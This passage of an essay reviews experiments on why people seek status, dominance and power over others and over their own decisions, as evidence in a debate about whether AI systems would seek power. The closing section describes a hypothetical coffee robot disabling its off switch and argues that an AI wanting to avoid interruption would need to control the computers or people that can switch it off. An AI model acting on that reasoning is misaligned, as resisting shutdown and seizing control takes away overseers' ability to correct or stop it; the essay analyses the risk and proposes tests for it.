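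However, dominance and prestige had only a small effect on the group's decision. Together they explained 84% of the variation in members' ratings of influence but only 12% of the variation in the behavioural measure. Part of the gap probably arises because the same people rated dominance, prestige and influence on one questionnaire. The behavioural measure is also rough, since a student who already agreed with everyone else would score well without persuading anybody. The average dominance score was only 2.3 out of 7, so few students can have been very frightening, and much of the dominance in these groups may have been just forceful talking.

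In a second experiment, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while they watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. After adjusting for how much each person spoke and where they sat, each extra point of perceived dominance added about 1.6 seconds of attention over the two minutes, and each extra point of perceived prestige added about 1.9 seconds. Sitting in the middle added about six seconds. The two-route theory predicts that people will watch anyone who might attack them and anyone they might learn from, but attention is weaker evidence of a person's rank than obedience.

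Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, followed 263 students in 66 groups over a 16-week semester as they worked on a project worth 30% of their grade. In week 2, both prestige (0.32) and dominance (0.20) were associated with higher rank. After that, a rise in prestige predicted a rise in rank. The estimate for dominance was smaller and consistent with zero, so Redhead and colleagues called that result inconclusive. Cheng (2020), in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, described the same study more confidently, writing that dominant students' influence had declined sharply or even ceased by the fourth week.

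Redhead and colleagues also found that rank raised later prestige more strongly than prestige raised later rank. People apparently come to admire whoever already has influence. So when a study finds that leaders are admired, their leadership may have caused the admiration.

### Whether coercion earns rank

Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, doubt that coercion earns people status unless it also benefits others. In their data, 2,751 people in 14 countries rated how 240 traits, acts and events would affect someone's "status and reputation" among peers. The items included being physically strong, being nasty to others and doing work for charity. Separate groups of Americans judged what each item revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and to harm them.

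An apparent ability to harm others was associated with higher status when considered alone. But many traits suggest that a person could do both harm and good. A strong man, for example, could bully his neighbours or defend them. Durkee and colleagues therefore estimated the separate effects of four judgements, which were a person's ability and willingness to benefit others and their ability and willingness to harm them, holding the other three constant each time. The ability and willingness to benefit others still predicted status well, with standardised effects between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to do harm had a small effect on men's status (0.11) and no clear effect on women's (0.06), and the willingness to do harm had no reliable effect on either.

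Zeng and colleagues reply that the word used for social standing made people think of prestige, and that some translations meant "reputation" or even "prestige". They also argue that the judgements of benefit and harm overlapped too much for the analysis to separate them. In reanalyses designed to handle this overlap, dominance had an important role, though a smaller one than prestige.

Zeng and colleagues seem right about the wording. Children on a school bus might say that a boy has a terrible reputation even though he always gets the back seat. In one study they cite, some 8- to 11-year-olds won time with a coveted toy by helping or giving advice, while others did just as well by pushing, grabbing and insulting. In small-scale societies, dominant men are more likely to get their way in disputes.

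Coercion can get people what they want, at least for a while. The evidence that it brings adults lasting rank is weaker, and Durkee's and Redhead's results both suggest that being useful matters more. But a formal position, which a bully in a student project lacks, can make coercion last. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues give the example of Henry Ford II, who built up the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980 while humiliating employees and telling those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building."

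### How groups resist coercive people

Cheng thinks dominance is less stable than prestige because a bully's victims usually outnumber him. In many primates, low-ranking animals join forces against an overbearing superior. Human coalitions of this kind are larger, last longer and work better, possibly because people can use language to coordinate and weapons to offset differences in strength. Zeng and colleagues describe how hunter-gatherers respond to a bully with criticism and ridicule, then ostracism and, as a last resort, execution. People can also leave for another band, which deprives the bully of their help.

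Combining against a bully is still difficult. Suppose he takes food worth 5 from each of ten people. Anyone who confronts him alone can expect to lose 18 through injury, so nobody does. If all ten confront him together, each keeps the food and can expect to lose only 1 through injury, for a net gain of 4. But each would gain 5 by staying at home while the other nine confronted him, so the group needs a way to ensure that everyone turns up. According to Cheng, dominant individuals make this harder by setting their allies on dissenters, restricting information and weakening the bonds between their subordinates.

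Hobbes thought people had reason to master others first because even weak people can kill a strong one together. The hunter-gatherer evidence suggests that this threat can also discourage people from trying to dominate others, because a man who tries may turn the whole camp against him. A camp that reliably punishes bullies restrains people in some of the ways Hobbes expected a common authority to.

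Groups seldom unite against prestigious people, because followers would lose the benefits that led them to defer. But Cheng notes that people can resent success they consider undeserved. Customs in many forager societies also limit what a successful hunter can gain materially from his skill. He has no right to distribute the meat, and his family gets no larger share, though people still admire him. Prestige can also become a source of dominance, since a popular leader's followers may be willing to punish people on his behalf.

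### Rank and reproduction

Natural selection could have favored a desire for rank only if people who gained rank tended to leave more descendants. Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine had less effect on family size. They counted physical size and strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as measures of status, so "status" here covers more than respect. Their measures of reproduction included the number of wives, births and surviving children.

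The average association between men's status and reproduction was 0.19, so status explained less than 4% of the variation in reproduction. The figure for other male primates was 0.80, although it covered only mating success. Selection could therefore have favoured traits that raised men's status, but status seems to matter much less for reproduction in men than in other male primates. Durkee and colleagues suggest that coalitions against aggressive men and lasting bonds between couples reduced the effect of rank on men's reproduction.

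Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, and foragers tend to have less inequality than farmers. Von Rueden and Jaeggi therefore tested whether status was less strongly associated with reproductive success among foragers, and found no significant difference. The association was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who tend gardens, 0.18 among farmers and 0.29 among herders, for whom there were only 15 results. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, a study of 90 human populations, likewise found that reproductive inequality varied little with how people got their food. So the benefits of status do not seem to come only from farming and inherited wealth.

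It is harder to say how much each route contributed. Zeng and colleagues reanalysed the data using physical formidability as a sign of dominance and hunting success as a sign of prestige. Both were associated with having more surviving children (0.18 and 0.30). But von Rueden and Jaeggi had warned that such measures do not separate the two routes cleanly, since people may fear a large man or want him as a leader or ally. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that men who could win fights had more children within marriage, while prestigious men had more children and fewer of their children died.

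None of this proves that higher rank led men to have more children. Good health, for example, could make a man both stronger and more fertile. The evidence is also mainly about men. Zeng and colleagues report that the effect of status on women's reproduction varies more between societies and that researchers have studied it less.

### Testosterone

If Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right to link dominance-seeking to testosterone, an AI system lacks one physical cause of the human drive, since it has no hormones.

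The link is complicated, however. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues cite a finding that people with high prestige tend to have lower resting testosterone than people with low prestige, so high testosterone is unlikely to explain why people pursue rank through skill and generosity. Men also have far more testosterone than women on average, yet members of Redhead's mixed groups rated women as no less dominant than men. Those ratings concerned behaviour in a student project, and the result might differ for physical aggression, which is more common among males.

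Rank may also affect testosterone. Cheng, Kornienko and Granger (2018) found that a person's prestige in a large social group predicted later changes in testosterone. In many societies, fathers have less testosterone than other men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that lower testosterone may shift men's status-seeking away from competing for mates and towards building social networks. If so, testosterone influences how men compete for rank, and men with less of it may want rank just as much.

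### From routes to motives

Most of this evidence concerns how people get rank, not why they want it. One set of students could win money and the other wanted a good grade, so both had ordinary reasons to influence their groups. A high influence score does not show whether a student also wanted control or admiration.

One of the statements that Redhead and colleagues used to measure dominance was "They enjoy having control over other members of the group". To rate it, classmates had to guess at a motive, and they may wrongly attribute enjoyment to someone who takes control only because a deadline is close.

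The evolutionary models also don't specify motives. The animals in the Hawk-Dove game need only want the food, and a rank order can form because an animal can do better by giving way than by fighting. In principle, the same could happen among simulated learning agents with no drive for rank. Deference to skilled people could also be a calculated choice, as when an apprentice flatters a master to get lessons. Chellappoo (2021) examined two studies that others had cited as evidence of an evolved bias towards copying prestigious people, and argued that the results could be explained equally well by people sensibly pursuing their goals.

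The reproductive evidence bears more on motives, though only indirectly. If rank brought men more children for much of human history, selection could have favoured a desire for rank itself, especially if people plan as imperfectly as Byrnes supposes. But selection could instead have favoured strength, skill and intelligence, which people then used to get food and mates. Emotions are better evidence of such a desire. According to Zeng and colleagues, dominance goes with arrogant pride, and prestige with pride in real accomplishments. Someone who takes pride in being respected gets something from the respect itself. Experiments could test how much people would give up for status alone.

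If people have an evolved desire for rank, Pinker's "alpha-male psychology" describes only part of it. Someone who wants to be admired usually has to be good at something other people value, and must avoid seeming like a bully. The desire for status may therefore keep some people from taking power by force. Byrnes fears that AI would lack this restraint.

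## Whether people value status and power for their own sake

If people want status and power only for the benefits they bring, they should not give up anything to get them when those benefits are absent. Most of the evidence about status comes from ordinary life, where status nearly always brings other benefits. Economists have designed experiments that give people power over others without such benefits.

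### Respect as a reward

Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from fields including psychology, sociology, economics and public health to find out whether the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They drew criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories and derived nine hypotheses from them. Among other things, they checked whether:

- people's well-being and health depend on their status
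- people work to gain and keep status, and react strongly to threats to it
- the desire for status derives from another motive, the need to belong
- the desire appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities

They concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. Self-esteem and mental and physical health seemed to depend on how much respect people received. People also closely tracked who ranked where in their groups, tried to appear useful, and preferred settings where they would rank higher.

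Some theorists had suspected that people want respect only to be accepted. Anderson and colleagues point out that acceptance and status differ. A woman may treasure a friend without deferring to her, and members of a group can be equally well accepted even though some have much higher status. If people wanted respect only to be accepted, those who already were would have little reason to want more respect. In their review, Anderson and colleagues found that the desire for status does not simply derive from the need to belong.

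However, a motive can be fundamental in this sense without being terminal. High status brings privileges, influence over joint decisions and better access to scarce resources, any of which could improve a person's health. Anderson and colleagues cite these rewards as a reason to expect a widespread desire for status even if one rejects evolutionary explanations. The desire for money would probably meet several of the same criteria, although most people want money for what it buys. Even if the desire for status does not come from the need to belong, it could still come from a desire for these other rewards.

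Other psychologists doubt that the desire for status is fundamental. Several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out, and wealth, power and good looks are only weakly related to happiness. Anderson and colleagues reply that none of these is the same as status. Income, for example, should earn a person respect only if she has more of it than the people around her, and in one university research group status depended on technical skill and had nothing to do with income. This is a reasonable reply, but some of their own evidence comes from studies of formal rank in organisations, which gives people power as well as status. They advise some caution about those studies.

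The reviewers left out studies of dominance, remarking that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. Four years later, Suessenbach and colleagues came closer to proposing one when they described a desire to coerce others. The review therefore provides evidence of a widespread desire for respect, but not of the desire to conquer that Pinker had in mind.

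An experiment can separate status from the money that usually comes with it. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had people compete for an all-or-nothing prize in a two-stage game. Participants gave up some material gain to obtain status that had no effect on their earnings. This is better evidence that people value status for its own sake than a link between respect and health would be. It is not conclusive, because participants might have hoped that impressing the others would bring them friendship or help after the game.

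Brain-imaging studies suggest that the brain responds to a rise in status much as it does to food or money. But most people want money as a means to other things, so a similar response to status does not show that they want status for its own sake. The coffee robot likewise came to value the key as highly as the delivery, but only as a means of making the delivery.

### The Power Game

Status requires other people's good opinion, but a person can control what happens to someone who never learns who she is. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) used such anonymous control to test whether people value power itself. In the study, 288 students at Pennsylvania State University played the researchers' Power Game.

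Each round involves two players, A and B. In Part I, both receive $12.30 unless A pays for the right to set B's payment, which can then be anything from nothing to $16.30. Over ten rounds, the price varies from $2 down to −$0.25, at which point A receives 25 cents for setting B's payment. B can never affect A's earnings, so A does not need power to protect herself. All the students made decisions as if they were A, without knowing which role they had.

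A student might pay because she enjoys deciding or because she wants B to receive a particular amount. Part II separates these motives. Suppose she paid $1 in Part I and gave B $16.30. She now chooses between two fixed outcomes:

| Outcome | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| The one she bought in Part I | $11.30 | $16.30 |
| The one she turned down in Part I | $12.30 | $12.30 |

If she paid because she wanted B to have $16.30, she should choose the first outcome again, since it costs her the same dollar and gives B the same amount. If she switches to the second, B's extra $4 was not worth a dollar to her, so she must have valued the right to set B's payment, which the dollar also bought her in Part I. Likewise, a student who paid $1 to leave B with nothing should do it again if the motive was spite.

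Pikulina and Tergiman based their main results on the 178 students who, in each part, paid at every price up to some limit and at none above it. They classified the students by the highest price they paid in each part:

| Highest price paid | What the student seems to care about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in either part | Only her own earnings | 47.8% |
| Something in Part I, nothing in Part II | Having power, but not B's earnings | 27.5% |
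| The same amount in both parts | B's earnings, but not power | 11.2% |
| Something in both parts, but more in Part I | Having power and B's earnings | 4.5% |
| Something in Part II, but less in Part I | B's earnings and avoiding power | 3.4% |
| Nothing in Part II, and refused 25 cents to choose in Part I | Avoiding power | 0.6% |
| Refused even the 25 cents in Part II | Unclear | 5.1% |

The researchers report that about 36% of students had preferences about power, with 32% liking it and 4% disliking it. The students who valued power but not B's earnings were willing to pay $1.08 for it on average, about 9% of what they would otherwise have received. This group made up 25.3% of students when the researchers included all 288.

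These students did not seem to have much use in mind for their power. They gave B $9.91 on average, but the amount varied a lot from round to round, whereas students who cared about B's earnings nearly always gave the maximum. They are a little like Bertrand Russell's politician, who wants the position and adopts whatever programme will get it for him.

A student who paid to look kind would have given B the maximum, since a generous gift cost no more than a small one. Confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because only 8% of this group reported finding anything confusing, compared with 13% of those who cared only about their own earnings. They also didn't pay just to see what would happen, since 82% of the group still qualified for it when the students played Part I again at the end. Those who did paid up to $1.24 on average the first time and up to $1.17 the second. Allport accepted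 that learned responses tend to fade when they are no longer rewarded. This one barely faded, but the whole session lasted at most an hour.

Pikulina and Tergiman then ran three altered versions of the game with new students:

| Version | Students with consistent choices | Share who valued power but not the other's earnings | Average highest price they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
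| A could give B no more than $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
| A chose a payment to a charity | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| A paid for a computer to set B's payment at random | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

Only two of the 50 students who set a charity's payment valued the choice for itself, although they could choose from the same range of amounts as in the original game. A general fondness for choosing therefore cannot explain the original result. However, some students may have cared how much the charity received, which would have put them in a different group. Only one of the 47 students in the computer version was in the group that valued power, so people seem to want to decide the other person's payment themselves rather than merely disturb it.

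### Control over worthless points

Gidseg tested 193 students at the University of Arizona with a version of the game in which they could spend up to $2 on power. In some rounds they could buy power over another student's earnings, and in others over points worth nothing. Many students spent as much to control the points as to control the money.

Students also often bought more power than they used. For example, if each dollar lets a student raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2, a student who spends $1 and then raises them by $1 has wasted 50 cents, unless she enjoyed having the larger range. Students bought just as much power whether or not the partner would later learn what they had done. Gidseg concluded that students in this experiment liked the range of choice itself rather than recognition for having it.

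The result for worthless points is hard to interpret, because changing a number that has no effect on a person gives little power over her. The students may have liked deciding anything about another person, however trivial, which would fit the charity result. Or they may have paid partly because buying power was the main thing to do in the session. The second explanation is difficult to exclude because the sums were so small and the students had come to the laboratory to take part in something.

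In Gidseg's classification, 28% of the students sometimes used their power to raise their partners' earnings and never to lower them, 10% did the reverse, and 37% did both. The remaining 24% bought power over money at most once in eleven rounds. A terminal desire for power can therefore lead to generous behaviour, harmful behaviour, or no consistent behaviour.

### Paying to make a choice that does not matter

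Gomez-Martinez and Herz first found a decision whose result a participant did not care about, then offered to sell her the right to make it. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico.

1. The participant divides points between two strangers. She can give them 2,000 each, or give one 3,000 and the other a smaller or larger amount that changes over ten rounds. If she prefers the equal split when the second stranger would get 1,500, and the unequal one when he would get 1,700, her point of indifference lies somewhere between. A computer program chooses each new amount to narrow it down. Suppose it turns out to be 1,600.
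2. She meets the same two options again, with two new strangers. Either she picks one, or another participant picks for her. Over ten more rounds she sees different prices for making the choice herself, from 500 points down to −500, where a negative price is a bonus.

Since she is indifferent between the options, she loses nothing by letting someone else pick. Her earnings do not depend on which option the strangers get, and she chooses in private, so the choice cannot win her admiration. If she still pays to make the choice, Gomez-Martinez and Herz infer that she values being the one who decides.

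They excluded 286 people for whom they could not find a point of indifference. The other 1,514 divided as follows:

| Attitude to making the choice | Share | Average price in this group | Share of their 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to make it | 41.4% | 163.5 points | 8.2% |
| Would neither pay to make it nor pay to avoid it | 39.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Gave up points to avoid it | 18.8% | 93.9 points | 4.7% |

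The average across everyone was 49.9 points in favour of choosing, or 2.5% of the 2,000 points. At 1,200 points to the pound, that is about 4p.

The method fails if the estimate of indifference is wrong, because a participant who prefers one option has an ordinary reason to choose for herself. For someone who chose consistently, the estimate was accurate to within about 10 points of one stranger's earnings. An error that small could explain giving up 160 points only if she cared 16 times as much about a stranger's points as about her own. About two-thirds of the sample were fully consistent, and they averaged 43.9 points, not far below the full sample's 49.9.

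Aversion to power was much more common here than in the Power Game, perhaps partly because Gomez-Martinez and Herz could detect weaker preferences. They changed the price in steps of 10 points, or 0.5% of the endowment, while a student in the Power Game had to turn down 25 cents, or 2%, to show a dislike of power. The decisions also differed, in that choosing between the two splits usually means favouring one stranger at another's expense, and some people would rather not be responsible for that.

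The people who paid to choose were more supportive than the others of army rule and of strong leaders who ignore parliament and elections, and less supportive of democracy. They were no more supportive of rule by experts. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of approval of hierarchy between groups, and put less weight on equality when dividing points.

These links were weak. After the researchers adjusted for personality, income and other differences, a person one standard deviation above average in willingness to pay was about 0.07 standard deviations above average in approval of strong leaders, or 0.12 among the fully consistent participants. Approving of a strong leader also differs from wanting to be one, since almost everyone under such a leader has less power. The experiment may have identified people who are comfortable with some people deciding for others,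 no matter who decides.

Answers to a standard questionnaire on the desire for power were barely related to willingness to pay after the same adjustments. Gomez-Martinez and Herz suggest this may be because such questionnaires mix the two motives.

Neither experiment can show where the taste for power comes from. It could have evolved, or, as Mill thought, people could have learned to value control because it so often gets them what they want. The average taste for power was positive in all six countries but much higher in Mexico than in the United States, so upbringing or culture may affect its strength. The taste seems separate from the wish to run one's own life, because no one else ever controlled the deciders' own earnings. People can value running their own lives for its own sake too. Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, found that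 people in nine countries value choosing for themselves even when it brings them no benefit.

### From pennies to public office

These experiments are good evidence that many people value power over others for its own sake. They do not show that this is the main reason people seek power in ordinary life, and Gomez-Martinez and Herz say that their design cannot compare the strengths of the intrinsic and instrumental motives. It tests only whether people still want power when it has no instrumental use. To compare the two, researchers would also have to measure how much people want power when it is useful.

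Suppose campaigning for mayor would cost a woman the equivalent of £10,000, and she has an even chance of winning. She values the office at £40,000 for the salary and the policies she could pass, and at another £2,000 for the pleasure of being in charge.

| What she values about the office | Expected gain | Does she run at a cost of £10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, policies and pleasure | £21,000 | Yes |
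| Salary and policies only | £20,000 | Yes |
| Pleasure only | £1,000 | No |

An experiment might correctly find that she wants power for its own sake, but she would run even without that desire. The desire would change her decision only if the choice were close, for example if campaigning cost £20,500.

Nobody has measured how people's taste for power grows with the amount of power on offer, so it is unclear how much it affects real decisions. If people would always give up 2.5% of their income to be in charge, someone earning £40,000 would give up £1,000 a year. But the taste would hardly matter outside the laboratory if people would give up only 4p, whatever the position.

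People may value power for its own sake more in real life than in the experiment. Students in the Power Game paid less when they had a narrower range of amounts to choose from, and a mayor has a far wider range. Gomez-Martinez and Herz regard their figure as a lower bound, partly because they studied only one narrow kind of power and partly because people may enjoy power more when it is also useful. People may also come to love power during a long career, as Bertrand Russell believed, and a one-hour session could not detect that. But people spend a few pence on whims that they would never organise their lives around. Winning real power can take years, and it often brings enemies and blame that the anonymous participants did not have to face.

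The participants were also students and members of an online panel, not people who had sought power. People who enjoy power are presumably more likely to pursue it, so they should be more common among politicians than in the general population. If the 41.4% who paid to choose were twice as likely as everyone else to run for office, they would make up about 59% of candidates, and the other 41% would still have some other reason for running.

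The same method could help test the useful-means view, because it can identify people who care little for power without relying on their careers. Researchers could start by asking how many of the 39.8% who would not pay to choose have held or sought positions of authority, and compare them with the people who paid. They would need to measure the desire for status separately, because the choices were private and someone who would not pay to decide for strangers might still run for mayor to be admired.

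## Power wanted for independence from others

A woman who would not pay a penny to decide what strangers earn might still run for mayor to stop officials from interfering with her business. She wants power as a means to autonomy. The social psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues argued in 2016 that people in general want power so that they can control their own lives rather than other people's.

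### Freedom and influence

Power can give its holder both influence over others and freedom from their influence. Lammers and colleagues ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to find out which of the two people want. The more people experienced power as autonomy, the more they wanted it, but experiencing it as influence made no difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, reduced their desire for power.

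Benefits Canada's *Autonomy cited as key factor in improving job satisfaction* describes a study that asked people to imagine a job. Half imagined working independently and could swap this for an influential post managing a team, which 74% refused. The other half imagined managing a team and could swap this for independence, which 62% accepted. People were therefore nearly two and a half times as likely to move towards autonomy (62%) as towards influence (26%). Cooper (2016) quotes the same ratio in *Autonomy could be the key to workplace happiness*.

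The second group's choice is stronger evidence, because people usually prefer to keep what they have. But the swap was imaginary, so they gave up nothing. Managing a team also brings work and blame, so some of the people who turned it down might have enjoyed the influence on its own.

Univers' *Power is not addictive* reports that Lammers also surveyed about 1,000 highly educated readers of the Dutch magazine *Intermediair*. Middle managers wanted power no more than non-managers did, and top managers wanted it less. Lammers attributes this to top jobs satisfying the desire for freedom. The result fits poorly with Bertrand Russell's view that the desire for power has no limit. However, top managers also have influence and few higher positions left to seek, so the survey cannot show whether freedom was what satisfied them.

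M. Ena Inesi and colleagues proposed in *Power and Choice* (2011) that power over others and choice in one's own life both satisfy a desire for control. If so, someone who lacks one should want the other more, and someone who has plenty of one should gain little from the other. Six experiments supported these predictions. The Association for Psychological Science's *We've Got to Have It Under Control* describes one in which people who had just imagined being powerless were more likely to prefer a shop with fifteen versions of a product to one with three. In another, people deprived of choice wanted powerful positions more. So an employee who cannot choose her own hours may start to want her manager's job, and letting her choose them might be enough to stop her wanting it.

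The two sets of findings do not fully agree. Inesi and colleagues found that power could make up for a lack of choice, but Lammers and colleagues found that gaining influence did not reduce the desire for power. One possible explanation is that influence satisfies people only when it frees them from someone else's control.

### Whether influence brings autonomy

Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, tested whether people who have influence also feel free. They asked 298 students, mostly women, to spend seven minutes writing about a past event. One group wrote about controlling others, one about having no control over others, one about being free of others' control, one about being under others' control, and one about shopping for groceries. The students then rated how much control they had had over what happened to others and to themselves. The researchers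 combined the results with those of three similar experiments, including two of the nine studies by Lammers and colleagues, which had 205 participants in the United States and 181 in India.

The table shows how much autonomy people felt when they controlled others, compared with the other events. The differences are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Controlling others, compared with | Difference in autonomy |
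|---|---|
| Being free of others' control | −0.70 |
| An ordinary event such as buying groceries | −0.09 |
| Having no control over others | 0.15 |
| Being under others' control | 1.41 |

The two middle differences are consistent with zero. People who recalled controlling others felt much freer than people who recalled being controlled, but no freer than people who recalled going shopping. Leach and colleagues suggest that gaining influence may restore lost autonomy but not raise it much further. In a separate survey of 266 students, those who felt they had more influence over others also felt somewhat more in control of their own lives (correlation 0.21). The link was stronger among students who felt less powerful.

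This could explain why power made up for a lack of choice in Inesi's experiments. It also suggests that the business owner may be making a mistake. Becoming mayor could free her if officials control her life, but if they are only a nuisance, voters and councillors may interfere with her far more than officials do now.

Recalled events may be a poor guide to jobs, though, since a person can control others for an afternoon without having lasting authority. *The growth and collapse of autonomy at work* (Mujcic and Oswald, 2025) used surveys that followed workers in Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom for years. Workers' feelings of autonomy rose until about the age of 40 and then fell, and their chance of having a managerial or supervisory job followed much the same curve. We would expect this if authority at work brings freedom, but both could change with age for other reasons.

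### What people give up to keep a decision

In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham abandoned what would have been the largest merger in history because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what in the new firm. They merged two years later, after one of the chief executives retired. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) mentions the case as anecdotal evidence that people value decision rights for their own sake, but the right to run a company also affects how much money its holder makes.

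Their experiment separates the two. One student, the principal, starts in control of a project. Whoever controls the project picks one of two versions and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. Only the person in control loses points for effort. The principal can keep control or hand it to another student, the agent, who usually earns more from the version that earns the principal less.

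The principal doesn't know how hard the agent would work, so she sets a minimum effort and hands over control only if the agent has chosen at least that much. At exactly that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

In one of the ten games, the principal receives 220 points if the project succeeds under her preferred version, 190 if it succeeds under the agent's, and 100 if it fails. Her best effort level is 60, which reduces her total by 36 points whether or not the project succeeds.

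| Who is in control | Chance of success | She gets if it succeeds | She gets if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with effort of 60 | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| The agent, with effort of 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| The agent, with effort of 65 | 65% | 190 | 100 | 158.5 |

A principal who cares only about her average earnings should set the minimum at 40. If she sets it at 65, she will keep control even when handing it over would earn her almost 22.5 points more, or about 17% of what the project is worth when she controls it.

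But she might have set a different minimum because of her attitude to risk, or because she cares what the agent earns. To allow for this, Bartling and colleagues later turned each principal's choices into two plain lotteries. One had the odds and payoffs she would face if she kept control, and the other had those she would face if the agent just met her minimum. Without telling her where the lotteries came from, they asked for the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each. At her minimum,

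value of the lottery with control + value of being in control = value of the lottery without control

If control has no value in itself, the lottery with control and the lottery without it should be worth the same to a principal. On average, the principals valued the lottery without control 16.7% more, and that difference is what they had been willing to give up to keep control. The principals were mainly students in Zurich, and most of them showed this premium.

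Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment and confirmed the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". They also had teams play as principals. Overall, teams valued control about as much as individuals did. In an exploratory comparison, teams that decided smoothly valued it much less, and teams with internal conflicts valued it much more.

The premium in Zurich was larger in the half of the games where the stakes were doubled. Nobody has shown that the taste for power over strangers also grows with the stakes, so there is more reason to think that the taste for keeping a decision matters outside the laboratory. Bartling and colleagues also cite research showing that entrepreneurs effectively give up earnings to be self-employed.

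### Independence, power and self-reliance

A principal who keeps control decides what happens to the agent, avoids being subject to the agent's decision, and carries out her own plan. Any of these could explain the premium. In Zurich, principals valued control more when their interests were closer to the agent's, which is some evidence against the first explanation. Bartling and colleagues had thought that a conflict of interest might make control more valuable, since some political scientists define power as getting one's way against people who want something else.

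Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the three motives by changing who would take over the project. They call the desire to carry out one's own decision "self-reliance".

| Who would take over | Whose earnings the principal's decision affects | Motives that could produce a premium |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Her own and that person's | Self-reliance, power, independence |
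| A computer program acting for a passive person | Her own and that person's | Self-reliance, power |
| A computer program acting for nobody | Her own | Self-reliance |

The value of power over someone else is the premium in the middle row minus the premium in the last row. The value of independence from another person's decisions is the premium in the first row minus the premium in the middle row. Participants in France and Japan were willing to give up money to keep control, but self-reliance was the only motive with a statistically significant positive effect in either country.

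In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) used an auction and reached a different answer. One player bid for the right to choose between two options that affected both players' earnings, and the other player chose if the bid failed. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguished a liking for freedom (my preferences determine what I get), a liking for power (my preferences determine what you get) and a dislike of interference (your preferences determine what I get). After allowing for attitudes to risk, they estimated that players valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. The evidence for the other two motives was weak.

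The experiments therefore conflict on whether people mind other people's decisions in particular. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the desire to carry out a decision already made may have crowded out the desire for independence in their game. Their principals chose a version and an effort level before learning who would be in control, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel's players bid before choosing anything, so they had no plan to carry out.

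Neither experiment found that people cared much about power over others. Many people did pay for such power in the Power Game and the six-country study, but in those studies no one else controlled the deciders' own earnings, so there was no stronger motive to obscure a taste for power. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that the earlier experiments on decision rights always involved control over one's own outcomes. They found an average taste for power worth 2.5% of a person's earnings. An effect that size could be real and still be too small to show up as a difference between two treatments.

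The desire to choose for oneself is common but varies a lot between countries. In Freundt and Herz's nine-country study, people who highly valued self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for making their own choices. Differences between countries seemed to go with a culture's acceptance of unequal power rather than its individualism, though nine countries are too few to be sure. People also value choice for others. *Freedom counts* (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, asking them to compare sets of options as outside spectators, and found that an overwhelming majority valued freedom itself.

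### Whether autonomy is the end of the chain

If many people seek power mainly to be independent, their ambition supports the useful-means view more than it first appears to, because they have a reason to seek power even if they don't want to rule anyone. But a supporter of the evolved-drive view could reply that people inherited a desire for autonomy rather than power, and that AI lacks that desire too.

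Psychologists disagree about whether power or autonomy is the basic need. *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs* (Schüler, Baumann and colleagues, 2018) compares two theories of human needs that overlap on achievement and closeness to others. The third need is power in one theory and autonomy in the other, self-determination theory. According to self-determination theory, people benefit from autonomy even if they do not particularly want it, although Van Assche (2018) notes that earlier studies of this had inconsistent results.

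A need in this sense is different from a terminal motive. A sailor needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it or wanted it. The money that people gave up in the delegation game is better evidence that they want control over their own affairs for its own sake. It doesn't show that the desire evolved, since people could have learned it, as Mill thought they learn to love money.

### A machine that does not want to be interrupted

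The coffee robot also disables its off switch to prevent interference, but only because interference would stop it from delivering the coffee. Both the robot and the business owner might seek power over other people because those people are obstacles to their goals, without any desire to rule them.

In the delegation game example above, a robot that cared only about its average score would set its minimum at 40 and hand over control to any agent who met it, whereas people hold out for more. The robot would not object to a supervisor who improved its score, or resent advice or monitoring that did not lower it. But it would have a reason to resist any interruption that lowered its score, even one that a reasonable person would accept as fair.

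Researchers could use the same game to look for a terminal desire for control in AI agents. An agent that repeatedly kept control, even when this made it do worse at its task, would show something like the human premium. It might do so because its training had rewarded control, as the trained-drive view suggests, or because it was imitating the people whose writing it had learned from. It might also have misjudged the odds, so researchers would need to ask it to value the two lotteries separately, as Bartling and colleagues did with people.

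It is also harder for an AI system than for a person to become independent without gaining power over others. The desire for independence often leads people away from power. A plumber who dislikes his boss can leave and work alone, and American pioneers who disliked neighbours could move west. An AI system has far fewer ways to be left alone because it runs on computers that other people own, power and can switch off. To be safe from interruption, it would have to control some of those computers or the people responsible for them.

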